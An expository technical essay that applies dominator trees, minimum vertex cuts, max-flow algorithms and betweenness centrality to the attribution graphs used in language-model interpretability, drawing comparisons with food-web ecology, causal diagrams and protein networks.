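Allesina and Bodini (2004), in *Who dominates whom in the ecosystem?*, computed dominator trees for 13 food webs of 25 to 155 nodes, where each node is a species or a group of species with the same predators and prey. They added a root, equivalent to a super-source, to represent the outside environment and joined it to every basal species (one that eats nothing else in the web). One species dominates another if all the energy that reaches the second must pass through the first.

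Of the 969 nodes, 90.8 per cent dominated only themselves, 5.2 per cent dominated one other node and 4 per cent dominated two or more. But removing certain nodes would eliminate many others. In a web of British grasses and insects, losing the grass *Elymus repens* would eliminate three nodes that depend on it directly and then five more that depend on those. In one web of 83 nodes, a single removal would eliminate 30. The Skipwith web had only one basal species, so removing that species would eliminate the whole web. Allesina and Bodini stress that such results depend heavily on where the root attaches. An attribution graph's dominators similarly depend on the choice of source.

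In *Googling Food Webs*, Allesina and Pascual (2009) then tested dominators against other measures. In simulations on 12 food webs, they repeatedly removed the species that a measure ranked highest, deleted any species left without a path from the root, and ranked the survivors again. They scored each sequence of removals by the area under the curve of total extinctions against removals. The score is 1 if the first removal destroys the web and approaches one half if there are no secondary extinctions. For comparison, they used a genetic algorithm to search intensively for the most destructive sequence. The averages below come from the best scores they published for each web.

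| Ranking method | Webs where it matched the genetic algorithm | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outgoing links | 0 of 12 | 0.80 |
| Closeness (short distances to other nodes) | 0 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Betweenness centrality | 1 of 12 | 0.83 |
| Dominators | 7 of 12 | 0.92 |
| Eigenvector method | 11 of 12 | 0.95 |

Dominators did clearly better than betweenness centrality and the number of links. Allesina, Bodini and Pascual (2009) found in *Functional links and robustness in food webs* that a highly connected species can have many links that add nothing to the web's robustness, which may be part of the reason. The eigenvector method did better still. It adapts Google's PageRank so that a species is important if important species rely on it, much as importance is passed backwards from the output when computing influence scores for pruning.

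Dominators did badly only on the Bridge Brook web, where they scored 0.59, lower than every other method. The likely cause is ties, since 23 of that web's 25 nodes dominated only themselves in the 2004 data and the ranking could hardly distinguish them. Without Bridge Brook, dominators average 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the genetic algorithm. Ties would be a serious problem in an attribution graph, where we should expect few or no dominators of the output.

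These simulations are a less independent test than they seem, because a simulated species dies out exactly when no path connects it to the root. For a single removal, the dominator tree is therefore correct by definition. Real ecosystems are harder to predict. *Using food web dominator trees to catch secondary extinctions in action* (2009) compares a tree's predictions with what happened after capelin, a small fish, collapsed in the Barents Sea, and finds both potential and drawbacks. Of the three capelin collapses there, the one in 1985–1989 affected predators most. The effects of the third were hardly traceable, probably because other food had become more available.

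Links in a food web only ever help the consumer, whereas an edge in an attribution graph can suppress its target, so blocking a path may raise the output. A missing link in most food webs means that ecologists have not recorded one species eating another, but in a pruned attribution graph it often means that the edge was weak. In *Secondary extinctions in ecological networks*, Allesina, Bodini and Bondavalli (2006) did something closer to pruning. They removed links below a rising threshold from eight food webs with measured flows and rebuilt the dominator tree each time.

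The simulations also treat survival as all or nothing, so a species with one small source of food counts as safe. *Effects of macroalgae loss in an Antarctic marine food web* instead counts a species as lost once its remaining share of incoming energy falls to a set threshold. Similarly, losing most of a logit's input may be enough to change the model's answer, even if some input remains.

Perhaps the most important difference is the direction of the error. Allesina and Bodini say their method underestimates secondary extinctions because it leaves out effects such as the loss of a predator that kept its prey in check. *Alteration of coastal productivity and artisanal fisheries* compares simulations based only on connections with simulations that also include population dynamics. The two show similar trends, but the food web is less robust in the dynamic version. So in ecology, the dominator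 tree gives roughly the minimum damage, provided consumers don't switch to new food. Self-repair in a language model resembles that switching, so removing a dominator may do less damage than the graph predicts.

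## Minimum vertex cuts: the smallest set of nodes that blocks every path

A node is not a dominator if even one path avoids it, so we should expect most attribution graphs to have no dominators between a token and the output. But a few nodes together may still block every path.

A vertex cut between a source $s$ and a target $t$ is a set of other nodes whose removal leaves no path from $s$ to $t$. A minimum vertex cut has as few nodes as possible. A dominator of $t$ (other than $s$ and $t$) is a vertex cut of size one, and the pairs of nodes that circuit designers look for are cuts of size two. Chuzhoy, Mosenzon and Trabelsi (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Global Minimum Vertex-Cut in Directed Graphs*, define a cut as a division of all the nodes into three groups: $L$, which contains $s$; $S$, the removed nodes; and $R$, which contains $t$. No edge may lead from $L$ to $R$, but edges from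 $R$ to $L$ are allowed.

In the example graph, every cut must contain $a$, because the path s–a–t has no other intermediate node. That leaves s–b–c–t and s–b–d–t, which we can block by removing either $b$ or both $c$ and $d$. So {a, b} and {a, c, d} are the only cuts in which every node is needed, and {a, b} is the only minimum cut. It doesn't include $c$, even though $c$ carries 80 per cent of the absolute path weight. If we removed $c$, s–a–t and s–b–d–t would remain, and we would need two more nodes to block them because they share no intermediate node.

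By Menger's theorem (1927), if no edge joins $s$ directly to $t$, the size of the minimum vertex cut equals the largest number of paths from $s$ to $t$ that share no intermediate node. The cut can't be smaller, because blocking each of these paths takes a different node. The harder part of the theorem is proving that a cut of this size always exists. In the example, the two separate paths that ruled out a dominator, s–a–c–t and s–b–d–t, mean that a cut needs at least two nodes, and {a, b} is a cut of that size.

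### Finding a minimum cut with maximum flow

Testing every set of nodes is too slow, since a graph of 200 features has about 65 million sets of four. The usual method uses network flows. Each edge has a capacity, which limits how much a flow can send along it. At every node other than $s$ and $t$, the amount flowing in must equal the amount flowing out. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow from $s$ to $t$ equals the smallest total capacity of any set of edges whose removal separates $s$ from $t$.

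That theorem is about removing edges, and we want to remove nodes. The standard solution is to turn each node into an edge, which produces what Chuzhoy and colleagues call a split graph:

1. Replace each feature $v$ with two nodes, $v_{in}$ and $v_{out}$. The edges that entered $v$ now enter $v_{in}$, and the edges that left $v$ now leave $v_{out}$.
2. Add an edge from $v_{in}$ to $v_{out}$ whose capacity is the cost of removing $v$. If we only care about the number of nodes, every cost is 1.
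3. Give all the original edges unlimited capacity, so that no minimum cut can include them.
4. Compute a maximum flow from $s$ to $t$, then find every node that we can still reach from $s$ through spare capacity. The features with a reachable in-half and an unreachable out-half form a minimum cut.

The example's split graph has ten nodes and twelve edges. One unit of flow along s–a–c–t and another along s–b–d–t use up the capacity of all four features. From $s$ we can still reach only $a_{in}$ and $b_{in}$, so the cut is {a, b}.

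Spare capacity includes the option to undo earlier flow. Suppose the shortcut edge a→t were missing and the first search had taken s–b–c–t. A second search through $a$ would reach $c$, which is already full. It could cancel the flow on b→c and redirect it through $d$, giving two separate paths. Without this option, the algorithm would stop after one path, and we would wrongly conclude that removing one node was enough to block every path.

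When every feature has weight 1, each successful search adds one path, so finding a cut of 20 nodes takes 21 searches. In a pruned graph of 50,000 edges, those searches take about a million steps.

It is important to ask the software for a cut between a chosen source and target, rather than for the graph's vertex connectivity. Vertex connectivity, which *Incremental Exact Vertex Connectivity* (Adena, Kern and colleagues, 2026) studies, is for a directed graph the smallest number of nodes whose removal leaves some node unable to reach another. In an attribution graph, the output can't reach the tokens even before any nodes are removed, so the vertex connectivity is always zero.

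### Ties between cuts

Adena and colleagues pause their search whenever it finds a cut and resume it when an edge is added, which keeps the cut up to date. We can do something similar with an attribution graph by adding its edges from strongest to weakest, measuring strength as before by the absolute weight of the paths that use each edge.

| Edges in the graph | Size of minimum cut | Minimum cuts |
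|---|---|---|
| s→a, a→c, c→t | 1 | {a}, {c} |
| plus s→b, b→c | 1 | {c} |
| plus b→d, d→t | 2 | {a, b}, {b, c}, {c, d} |
| plus a→t | 2 | {a, b} |

Adding edges never shrinks the minimum cut, but it can change every node in it. With seven edges, there are three minimum cuts. The algorithm returns {a, b} because it searches from $s$ and finds the minimum cut nearest to $s$. A search backwards from $t$ would return {c, d}. A researcher who ran only the first search might conclude that $c$ was unimportant, although it is in two of the three cuts.

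The two searches return the same set only if the minimum cut is unique, so running both shows whether there is a tie. To test whether a node belongs to at least one minimum cut, we can delete it and check whether the minimum cut capacity falls by that node's full capacity. All four features pass this test in the seven-edge graph, but only $a$ and $b$ pass once we add a→t.

### Cuts that hug the inputs

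In the full example, the minimum cut consists of the two nodes that $s$ feeds directly. If $s$ has no edge to $t$, the nodes $s$ feeds always form a cut, but often not a very useful one, because removing every feature that reads a token is much the same as removing the token.

Shortcut edges to the output force cuts closer to the source. If every feature had its own edge to the output, each feature $u$ that $s$ feeds would be the only intermediate node on a path s–u–t, so every cut would have to contain all of these features. Real graphs can come close to this. In the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues found that every group of features had a direct edge to the logit as well as a route through later groups. These direct edges represent attention heads that move information to the final position without passing through another MLP. To block every path through the "Digital" features, a cut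 therefore has to include those features, because removing the D features or the "DAG" features leaves the direct edge from "Digital" to the logit in place.

We can push the cut away from the inputs by giving early features larger weights and minimizing the cut's total weight. In the example, the cut can include either $b$ or both $c$ and $d$. If $b$ has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c, d\}$ tie at 3. If $b$ has weight 3, the minimum-weight cut is $\{a, c, d\}$, even though it has more nodes. An infinite weight excludes a feature from the cut, but if we exclude $a$, no cut remains.

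The node weights should reflect the cut's purpose. Someone planning an intervention might base a feature's node weight on how much removing it disrupts the model on unrelated prompts. For monitoring, the node weight could be the feature's false alarm rate.

Weighting each node by the share of absolute path weight that passes through it doesn't work well. Every path crosses a cut at least once, so the shares of the nodes in a cut add up to at least 100 per cent. Any cut that every path crosses exactly once reaches this minimum, whether it is near the inputs or near the output. For example, the nodes in the cut {a, b} have shares of 72 and 28 per cent. We therefore can't use these shares to choose between two such cuts.

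### When the source feeds the output directly

If an edge joins $s$ to $t$, removing other nodes can't block it, so no vertex cut exists, and Chuzhoy and colleagues treat the minimum as infinite. An unpruned attribution graph will usually have such an edge, because tokens and error nodes can have edges straight to the logits and few of those edges will have a weight of exactly zero. For the last token in the prompt, the edge is built into the model, because the running vector at that position starts from the token's own embedding and the model computes the logits from the same vector after the final layer.

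The simplest remedy is to set the direct edge aside, compute a cut for the rest of the graph, and report the edge's weight with the result. If we added an edge s→t of weight 0.05 to the example, the output would be 1.00, and removing {a, b} would block all of it except the 0.05 carried by the direct edge.

We could also put an artificial node on the direct edge and give it a weight. If the cut includes this node, the corresponding intervention is to block that connection in the model. Connections from earlier tokens run through attention heads, which we could also add to the graph as nodes.

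We could also change the endpoints. The target could be a late feature, such as one for saying "DAG", but the cut would then not account for influence that reaches the logit by other routes. If we use a super-source that isn't joined to the error nodes, we could let the algorithm remove tokens. A cut would then always exist, but it might just be the list of tokens. Pruning may also delete a weak direct edge, but then the cut holds only in the pruned graph.

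### What blocking every path guarantees

A vertex cut has a clear causal meaning if the graph is a correct causal diagram. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995), arrows represent direct causal influence. Intervening on a variable replaces whatever normally determines it with a fixed value, which removes the arrows into it. If a vertex cut intercepts every directed path from $X$ to $Y$ and we hold its variables fixed, changing $X$ can't affect $Y$. For instance, suppose diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol. If we could hold a person's cholesterol fixed, changing their diet wouldn't affect their risk of heart disease.

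Intercepting every directed path is also the first condition of Pearl's front-door criterion, which says when we can estimate a causal effect without an experiment. In Pearl's example, if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, we can estimate smoking's effect from measurements of all three, even if an unobserved gene influences both smoking and cancer. The other two conditions rule out certain kinds of hidden common cause. *Linear-Time Algorithms for Front-Door Adjustment in Causal Graphs* (2022) gives a method for finding a set of variables that meets all three conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph, and the user can specify which variables the set must include and which it may include. Interpretability researchers can set a feature's activation directly, so only the first condition matters to them.

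In the example, if we hold $a$ and $b$ at their recorded values of 1.0 and 0.5, the output stays at 0.95 whatever we do to $s$. If we hold only $c$ at its recorded value of 1.0, doubling $s$ lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.90, because $s$ still affects the output through s–a–t (0.10) and s–b–d–t (−0.15). Setting the whole cut to zero also makes the output independent of $s$, but changes the output to 0. Holding a cut fixed is therefore a good test of whether it blocks every path, while setting it to zero shows how much the blocked paths contributed.

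This guarantee holds even if the features interact nonlinearly, because Pearl's variables can be any function of their causes. But it does require the graph to contain every arrow. Pearl points out that the real assumptions in a diagram lie in the arrows it leaves out, and an attribution graph leaves out any influence that works by changing attention patterns. In the acronym graph, the word "National" had very little influence on the logit. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, and a cut computed from that graph would miss any such influence.

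### Redundant routes

The best reason to use vertex cuts is that they can handle redundancy. When two routes can each produce the answer, neither contains a dominator, and ablating a node on one route may change very little. A minimum cut includes at least one node from each route, so a researcher can use it to choose which nodes to ablate together. On the addition prompt, for example, a cut would have to block both the path for the last digit and the path for the rough size.

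Near-duplicate features are a milder form of redundancy. Suppose a transcoder splits $c$, the dominator in the five-edge version of the example, into three similar features. If every feature has weight 1, the three copies have a total weight of 3 and $\{a, b\}$ has a weight of 2, so the minimum cut moves to $\{a, b\}$ only because the transcoder split one concept more finely than the others. If each copy has weight 1/3 instead, their total weight is 1 and the three copies become the minimum cut. We still have to decide which features are copies, but we avoid the cycles that merging them can create.

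A minimum cut may also be too large to be very useful. If it has 40 features, blocking all of them stops the source from influencing the target through the graph, but few people would call them a bottleneck. By Menger's theorem, there are then 40 separate routes from the source to the target, which is strong evidence that the graph has no narrow point between them.

Like dominance, the count doesn't depend on how strong those routes are. We could instead look for the smallest set that blocks most of the absolute path weight, much as Sabrin and Dovrolis did with path counts. In the example, $c$ alone blocks 80 per cent, $\{c, d\}$ blocks 92 per cent and $\{a, b\}$ blocks all of it. But the maximum-flow method above doesn't solve this problem, and we would again have to choose a threshold.

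### Flow through attention

Interpretability researchers have used maximum flow before, but to trace attention between tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, wanted to know how much each input token contributes to a later position. They built a graph with a node for every token position at every layer. Its edges are attention weights, averaged over the heads in a layer and mixed equally with a term for the running vector that each position carries forward:

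$$A = 0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I$$

Attention flow treats these weights as capacities and scores a token by the maximum flow between it and the later position. The same paper introduced attention rollout, which multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results, as we did with path weights. In attention flow, a path can carry only as much as its smallest edge allows, and we can't add up the paths' individual limits because paths may share an edge.

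To compare the two calculations on the example, we use absolute edge weights as capacities. The smallest edges on the four paths are 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.8. But s–b–c–t and s–b–d–t share the edge s→b, which has a capacity of 0.5, and the maximum flow is 1.4. The products add up to 1.25. The maximum flow is the most that could get through, while the products follow the proportions set by the weights.

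In a small model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, both methods matched the effects of blanking out tokens better than raw attention did in layers above the first. Every position in that model could attend to every other. In models that generate text, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, which biases both methods towards early tokens unless we correct for it.

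*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) lets capacities depend on gradients as well as attention weights. A capacity can be the average attention weight, the positive part of the output's gradient with respect to that weight, or the positive part of the product of the weight and that gradient. A super-source connects to the tokens at one end of the network, and a super-target connects to those at the other.

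They also found that the original method can give more than one set of scores, because different flows can reach the same maximum and may score the tokens differently. Two equivalent ways of building the graph gave different scores for every sentence they tried. They fix this by adding a penalty that grows without limit as the flow on an edge approaches zero or its full capacity, which leaves only one best flow. They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among the members of a group. This follows almost directly from how they define the value of a group of tokens, which is the sum of the flows through its members.

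Both methods treat token positions as nodes, assign capacities to attention edges, and produce a score for each token, so neither computes a vertex cut over features. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, each maximum flow has a matching minimum cut, but that cut consists of attention connections. The graphs have no nodes for the MLPs.

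## Betweenness centrality: nodes that lie on many shortest routes

Betweenness centrality gives every node a score, so it can rank individual nodes even when a graph has many separate routes, where dominators and vertex cuts are of little help. The sociologist Linton Freeman introduced it in 1977 to find people who stand between others in a communication network and can therefore pass on, withhold or distort messages between them.

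For each pair of other nodes, $x$ and $y$, we take the shortest paths from $x$ to $y$ and work out what share of them contains $v$. The betweenness of $v$ is the sum of these shares:

$$C_B(v) = \sum_{x \neq v \neq y} \frac{\sigma_{xy}(v)}{\sigma_{xy}}$$

Here $\sigma_{xy}$ is the number of shortest paths from $x$ to $y$, and $\sigma_{xy}(v)$ is the number of those that contain $v$. In a directed graph, a pair counts only if a path leads from $x$ to $y$.

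Suppose every edge has length 1. In the example graph, four pairs have a shortest path with a node in between. There are two shortest paths from $s$ to $c$, one through $a$ and one through $b$, so $a$ and $b$ get half a point each. The only path from $s$ to $d$ runs through $b$, so $b$ gets a full point. There are two shortest paths from $b$ to $t$, one through $c$ and one through $d$, so $c$ and $d$ get half a point each. The shortest path from $s$ to $t$ is s–a–t, so $a$ gets a full point. In total, $a$ and $b$ score 1.5, and $c$ and $d$ score 0.5.

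For the pair $s$ to $t$ alone, $a$ scores 1 and $c$ scores 0, because the path s–a–t has one edge fewer than the paths through $c$. Yet $c$ carries 80 per cent of the absolute path weight, and s–a–t carries only 8 per cent.

A node with a share of 1 lies on every shortest path between a pair. White and Borgatti (1994) quote a passage describing communication between two people as "completely at the whim" of a third who has a share of 1, but this applies only to messages that take a shortest path. A dominator of $t$ always has a share of 1 for the pair $s$ to $t$, however we measure length, because every path from $s$ to $t$ contains it. But a node with a share of 1 may not be a dominator. Here $a$ has a share of 1, and the path s–b–c–t avoids it.

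### Brandes's algorithm

Computing the shares separately for every pair and every node in between takes time proportional to $n^3$ for $n$ nodes. Brandes (2001), in *A Faster Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality*, found a way to add up all the pairs with the same starting node at once. Write $\delta_x(v)$ for the sum of $v$'s shares over all pairs that start at $x$. Then

$$\delta_x(v) = \sum_{w} \frac{\sigma_{xv}}{\sigma_{xw}} \left(1 + \delta_x(w)\right)$$

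where the sum runs over the nodes $w$ that come immediately after $v$ on a shortest path from $x$. The 1 stands for the pair that ends at $w$, and $\delta_x(w)$ stands for the pairs that end beyond it.

The algorithm searches forward from $x$, counting shortest paths, and then works back from the farthest nodes. Starting from $s$ in the example, there are two shortest paths to $c$ and one to every other node. On the way back, $t$ adds one point to $a$, $d$ adds one to $b$, and $c$ adds half a point to both, so $a$ and $b$ each have 1.5. Starting from $b$ adds half a point each to $c$ and $d$, and starting from any other node adds nothing.

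For a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, the whole calculation takes $O(nm)$ time if every edge has length 1 and $O(nm + n^2 \log n)$ if lengths vary. It needs memory only for the graph itself, whereas earlier methods stored a number for every pair of nodes. Brandes tested it on a network of 4,259 drug users with 61,693 directed, weighted links. The calculation took 448 seconds on a computer of the time, and nobody had previously been able to compute betweenness for the full network.

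Attribution graphs have no cycles, so one pass through the nodes, in an order that follows the edges, finds all the shortest paths from a given node, whatever the edge lengths. This removes the $\log n$ term. Computing betweenness for a pruned graph with 500 nodes and 50,000 edges takes about 25 million steps. With the 7,500 features that Hanna and Ameisen keep and, say, five million edges, it takes nearly 40 billion, which is slow but feasible.

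### Measuring the length of an edge

Hop counts ignore the edge weights. We can instead give each edge the length $-\log|w|$. The shortest path between two nodes is then the path with the largest absolute path weight, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying weights.

In the example, the strongest path from $s$ to $t$ is now s–a–c–t. The strongest path from $a$ to $t$ also runs through $c$ (0.8, against 0.1 for the shortcut), as does the strongest path from $b$ to $t$ (0.4, against 0.3 through $d$). Counting the pairs that end at $c$ and $d$ as well gives scores of 3 for $c$, 2 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 0 for $d$.

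| Length of an edge | Pairs | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hops) | all | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (hops) | s to t | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −log of absolute weight | all | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| −log of absolute weight | s to t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute weight | all | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows an easy mistake. Brandes describes weights as measuring, for example, the strength of a link, but the algorithm adds them up as distances. If we give it the attribution weights unchanged, it treats the strongest edges as the longest, and $c$ drops from first place to last.

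Taking logarithms turns a weight of 1 into a length of zero and a weight above 1 into a negative length, but Brandes assumes all lengths are positive. The single pass through an acyclic graph doesn't need this assumption. We can also avoid negative lengths by scaling the edges as in pruning.

Pruning affects betweenness very differently under the two definitions of length. In the example, an edge threshold of 0.95 removes only a→t. By hops, the three remaining paths from $s$ to $t$ then tie at three edges each, and the share of $c$ rises from 0 to two thirds. With logarithmic lengths nothing changes, because no strongest path used a→t. This is a good reason to use logarithmic lengths when computing betweenness on a pruned graph.

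But with logarithmic lengths, a path that is almost as strong as the strongest one gets no credit. Exact ties between real weights are very rare, so each pair of nodes has one strongest path, which gets the whole point. If the weight of d→t were −0.7 instead of −0.5, b–d–t would have an absolute weight of 0.42, narrowly more than b–c–t. One point would move from $c$ to $d$, and $c$ would tie with $a$. For a single pair, the score is path frequency with $k = 1$, so it also ignores every path below the cutoff.

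Near-duplicate features make this worse. If a transcoder splits $c$ into two equal halves, the path from $b$ to $t$ through each half has weight 0.2, so the path through $d$ is now the strongest. Each half scores 1 point, the same as $b$ and $d$. The score of $a$ rises from 2 to 3, because $a$ now lies on the strongest paths to two features instead of one.

### Which pairs to count

Freeman's sum includes every pair, and many of those pairs are irrelevant to the answer. With logarithmic lengths, for instance, $b$ gets its only point from the pair $s$ to $d$. If we count only the pairs that end at $t$, $c$ still scores 3, $a$ scores 1, and $b$ and $d$ score 0. This version seems to me more useful for studying one output, and it takes only one backward pass.

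Counting all pairs also favours nodes in the middle of the model. A node can lie between two others only if one comes before it and the other after it, so its highest possible score is the number of nodes that can reach it times the number it can reach. In a densely connected graph of $n$ nodes, this maximum is about $0.25n^2$ for a feature halfway through the model and $0.09n^2$ for one a tenth of the way through. Dividing each score by its maximum would correct for position, and in the example it would give $a$ and $c$ a score of 1, $b$ one third and $d$ 0. But it would also give a score of 1 to an obscure feature that links one node to one other.

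We can also count only pairs that run from an input to the output. As in path counting, we then have to decide whether error nodes are inputs. A 20-token prompt in an 18-layer model has 360 error nodes before pruning, or 18 per token. If each source counts equally, the nodes with the highest centrality are mostly features on routes from error nodes. Leaving error nodes out of the inputs, or weighting each pair by how much its source influences the output, gives a more sensible result.

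### Negative edges

A negative weight has no real logarithm, which is why the calculations above use absolute values, at the cost of treating suppression like promotion.

Deleting the negative edges is simpler but can mislead, because two suppressing edges in a row promote the answer, and deleting them removes a path with a positive weight. If the sign matters, it is better to track it along the whole path by making two copies of every node, one for paths with a positive product so far and one for paths with a negative product. A positive edge stays within the same set of copies, and a negative edge crosses to the other. In the example, the strongest path to the positive copy of $t$ is s–a–c–t, and the only path to the negative copy is s–b–d–t. We can then report separately that $a$ and $c$ lie on the main promoting route and $b$ and $d$ on the main suppressing one.

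### A ranking when nothing is unavoidable

Despite these complications, betweenness can rank nodes in graphs where the stricter measures are of little use. The full example has no dominator between $s$ and $t$, and its minimum vertex cut excludes $c$, but betweenness with logarithmic lengths ranks $c$ first. In a graph where the minimum cut has 40 nodes, betweenness scores can help a researcher choose which nodes to examine first. Unlike path frequency, betweenness doesn't require choosing $k$. Zhao and colleagues could include it among the inputs to their error detector because it can be computed for every graph.

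Unlike a count of each node's edges, betweenness can also pick out a node that has few edges but connects two busy parts of the graph.

Removing a high-ranking node may still do little damage. Conway argues that betweenness is not a valid measure of resilience in transport networks, where planners often use it to judge how much a particular link matters. It could also fail in an attribution graph. If two separate routes between the same two nodes have weights of 0.41 and 0.40, betweenness counts only the first, but blocking that route leaves almost half of their combined influence in place.

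### Counting more than the shortest paths

Freeman later objected to counting only shortest paths. In *Centrality in valued graphs*, Freeman, Borgatti and White (1991) pointed out that information may take a roundabout route, and that the original measure ignored the strength of ties. They proposed flow betweenness, which treats edge weights as capacities. For each pair of other nodes, we find the maximum flow and measure how much of it must pass through $v$. In their five-person example, the maximum flows between pairs not including person $b$ added up to 20 units, and 5 of those had to pass through $b$, giving $b$ a score of 0.25.

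*flowbet* (Butts), the documentation for a function in the statistics language R, gives a simple way to compute this by removing the node and measuring how much the maximum flow falls. In our example, with absolute weights as capacities, the maximum flow from $s$ to $t$ is 1.4. It falls by 0.9 without $a$, 0.8 without $c$, 0.5 without $b$ and 0.3 without $d$.

Newman, in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* (2005), describes the definition differently, as the most flow that could pass through a node while the total stays at its maximum. As with attention flow, different flows can reach the same maximum. Up to 1.0 can pass through $c$ if $b$ sends some of its flow that way instead of through $d$, but $a$ can never carry more than 0.9. So $c$ ranks first under Newman's description, while $a$ ranks first under the earlier one.

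Newman's own proposal, random-walk betweenness, uses random walks instead of best routes. A walker starts at one node and moves along edges at random until it reaches a chosen target. A node's score is the net number of times the walker passes through it, averaged over all pairs of start and target nodes, so passing through and coming back counts as zero. On an undirected network, this equals the electric current through the node when every edge is a resistor.

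Newman compared the measures on two small networks, each with two groups of five nodes. In the first, nodes A and B link the groups directly, and node C lies on a slightly longer route between them. C's shortest-path betweenness was 0.200, the same as that of ordinary group members, but its random-walk betweenness was 0.333, compared with 0.269 for ordinary members. In the second network, C's route added nothing to the maximum flow between the groups. C's flow betweenness was 0.004, compared with 0.024 for ordinary members, but its random-walk betweenness was again higher than theirs.

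The walk still makes sense on an attribution graph, although the comparison with electric current no longer holds because the edges are directed. The walk is also simpler, because the walker can never return to a node it has left. It can start at the output and move backwards, choosing among the edges into each node in proportion to their absolute contribution. In the example, it goes from $t$ to $c$ with probability 0.80, to $d$ with 0.12 and to $a$ with 0.08. From $c$ it goes to $a$ with probability 0.80. It therefore visits $c$ on 80 per cent of walks, $a$ on 72, $b$ on 28 and $d$ on 12.

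Ameisen and colleagues' pruning method computes these same influence scores. The matrix $B$ adds up the probabilities of reaching a node in one step, two steps and so on, which gives the expected number of visits. Pruning an attribution graph this way therefore involves computing a form of random-walk betweenness.

### Matching the measure to the flow

With so many versions, we need a reason to prefer one. Borgatti argues in *Centrality and network flow* (2005) that every centrality measure assumes something about how traffic moves, such as whether it follows shortest paths or wanders, and whether a node hands an item on or copies it to its neighbours. Borgatti's simulations showed that the standard formulas fully apply only to the kind of flow they assume and give the "wrong" answer for others. Bockholt and Zweig explain in *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by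 empirical flow data* (2021) that betweenness assumes that an indivisible item travels along a shortest path and that equal amounts travel between every pair of nodes, which might be roughly true of a parcel service.

Influence in an attribution graph, unlike a parcel, takes every path at once, and a feature affects each of its targets in full instead of dividing its activation among them. In the example, $s$ has a value of 1 but adds 1.0 to $a$ and 0.5 to $b$. Flow betweenness assumes that the amount entering a node equals the amount leaving it, which isn't true here. A random walk forwards from $s$ doesn't fit either, because the walker has to choose between $a$ and $b$. It visits $c$ on only 73 per cent of walks and $d$ on 20 per cent.

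The backward walk fits much better because a node's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so we can divide the credit for it among the sources. The fit is imperfect when some of those edges cancel. Still, I think Borgatti's argument fairly clearly supports using the influence score, rather than shortest-path betweenness, to measure how much influence passes through a node in an attribution graph. *Routing Betweenness Centrality*, by Dolev, Elovici and Puzis, generalizes betweenness to any routing rule that avoids loops. Its measure can also score a group of nodes together, which would help with near-duplicate features.

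Bockholt and Zweig tested how much a mismatch matters in practice by replacing the assumptions behind betweenness and closeness (a measure of short distances to other nodes) with the behaviour of real traffic in four datasets. One dataset came from a game in which people click from one Wikipedia article to another in as few steps as they can. Five players went from "Train" to "Apple", which takes at least three clicks, and all five took longer routes through "Food", which isn't on any shortest path. In almost all the datasets, the overall rankings stayed quite similar. However, individual nodes moved a lot, including some near the top. That is discouraging for anyone looking for bottlenecks, because they rely on the top of the ranking.

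### Essential genes in yeast

The best-known evidence that betweenness identifies important nodes comes from biology. *The Importance of Bottlenecks in Protein Networks* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2007) defines bottlenecks as the 20 per cent of proteins with the highest betweenness and hubs as the 20 per cent with the most connections. It then compares how often each kind of protein is essential, meaning that deleting its gene kills the yeast. Because essentiality is measured by deleting genes, the study tests more than whether two descriptions of a network agree.

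Betweenness correlates with the number of connections, at 0.49 in the network of proteins that bind to each other and 0.67 in the regulatory network, where some proteins switch genes on or off. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues compared hubs that weren't bottlenecks with bottlenecks that weren't hubs. In the regulatory network, whose edges have a direction, bottlenecks tended to be essential whether or not they were hubs, while hubs that weren't bottlenecks did not. Swi1p, for example, has only 23 targets, too few to be a hub, but about 10,000 shortest paths run through it, and yeast can't live without it.

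The binding network, whose edges have no direction, gave the opposite result. Bottlenecks that weren't hubs were more often essential than proteins that were neither ($p < 10^{-5}$), but the evidence was far stronger for hubs that weren't bottlenecks ($p < 10^{-267}$). P-values also depend on the size of each group, so they don't measure how large the difference was, but Yu and colleagues describe the number of connections as a much better predictor in this network. They suggest that betweenness matters where information flows in a definite direction, and they found that bottlenecks in signalling pathways within the binding network were also more likely to be essential. Changing the cutoff from 20 per cent to other values between 10 and 40 per cent made no significant difference.

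Attribution graphs have directed edges, so the regulatory result is more relevant. But the study counted hops over all pairs, because the networks record only whether a link exists. That version of betweenness puts $c$ in joint last place in our example. We therefore can't infer from the yeast result whether logarithmic lengths would predict the effects of ablation, and the results may be quite different in a network where some edges are a hundred times stronger than others.

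Later work on human proteins supports only some of these findings. *Human Cancer Protein-Protein Interaction Network* reports that hubs are more important than bottlenecks for characterising essential genes, as in the yeast binding network. In *Identifying potential survival strategies of HIV-1 through virus-host protein interaction networks*, the human proteins with the highest betweenness are "highly documented" ones, led by the tumour protein p53. These proteins may be central, or they may only appear so because biologists have looked for more of their connections. *Network Topology and Interactomic Analysis Reveal the Regulatory Framework* uses betweenness to find bottlenecks but calls their central position a theoretical prediction, because a fixed map of interactions may not capture where a protein is in the cell or how long it lasts.

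Yu and colleagues found that bottleneck proteins in lasting complexes tended to be essential, but those that bind to different partners at different times did not. The binding network combines interactions from many conditions, so a protein that changes partners can look like a bridge between groups that it never connects at any one moment. Merging attribution graphs from several prompts could cause the same problem. If one prompt contributes the edge into a feature and another contributes the edge out of it, the merged graph contains a path that influence did not follow in either prompt.

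## Whether unavoidable nodes exist in the model or only in the pruned graph

Merging graphs can add paths that carried no influence, while pruning deletes paths that carried some. A well-used node can therefore look unavoidable after pruning. In the example, removing three weak edges made $c$ a dominator of $t$.

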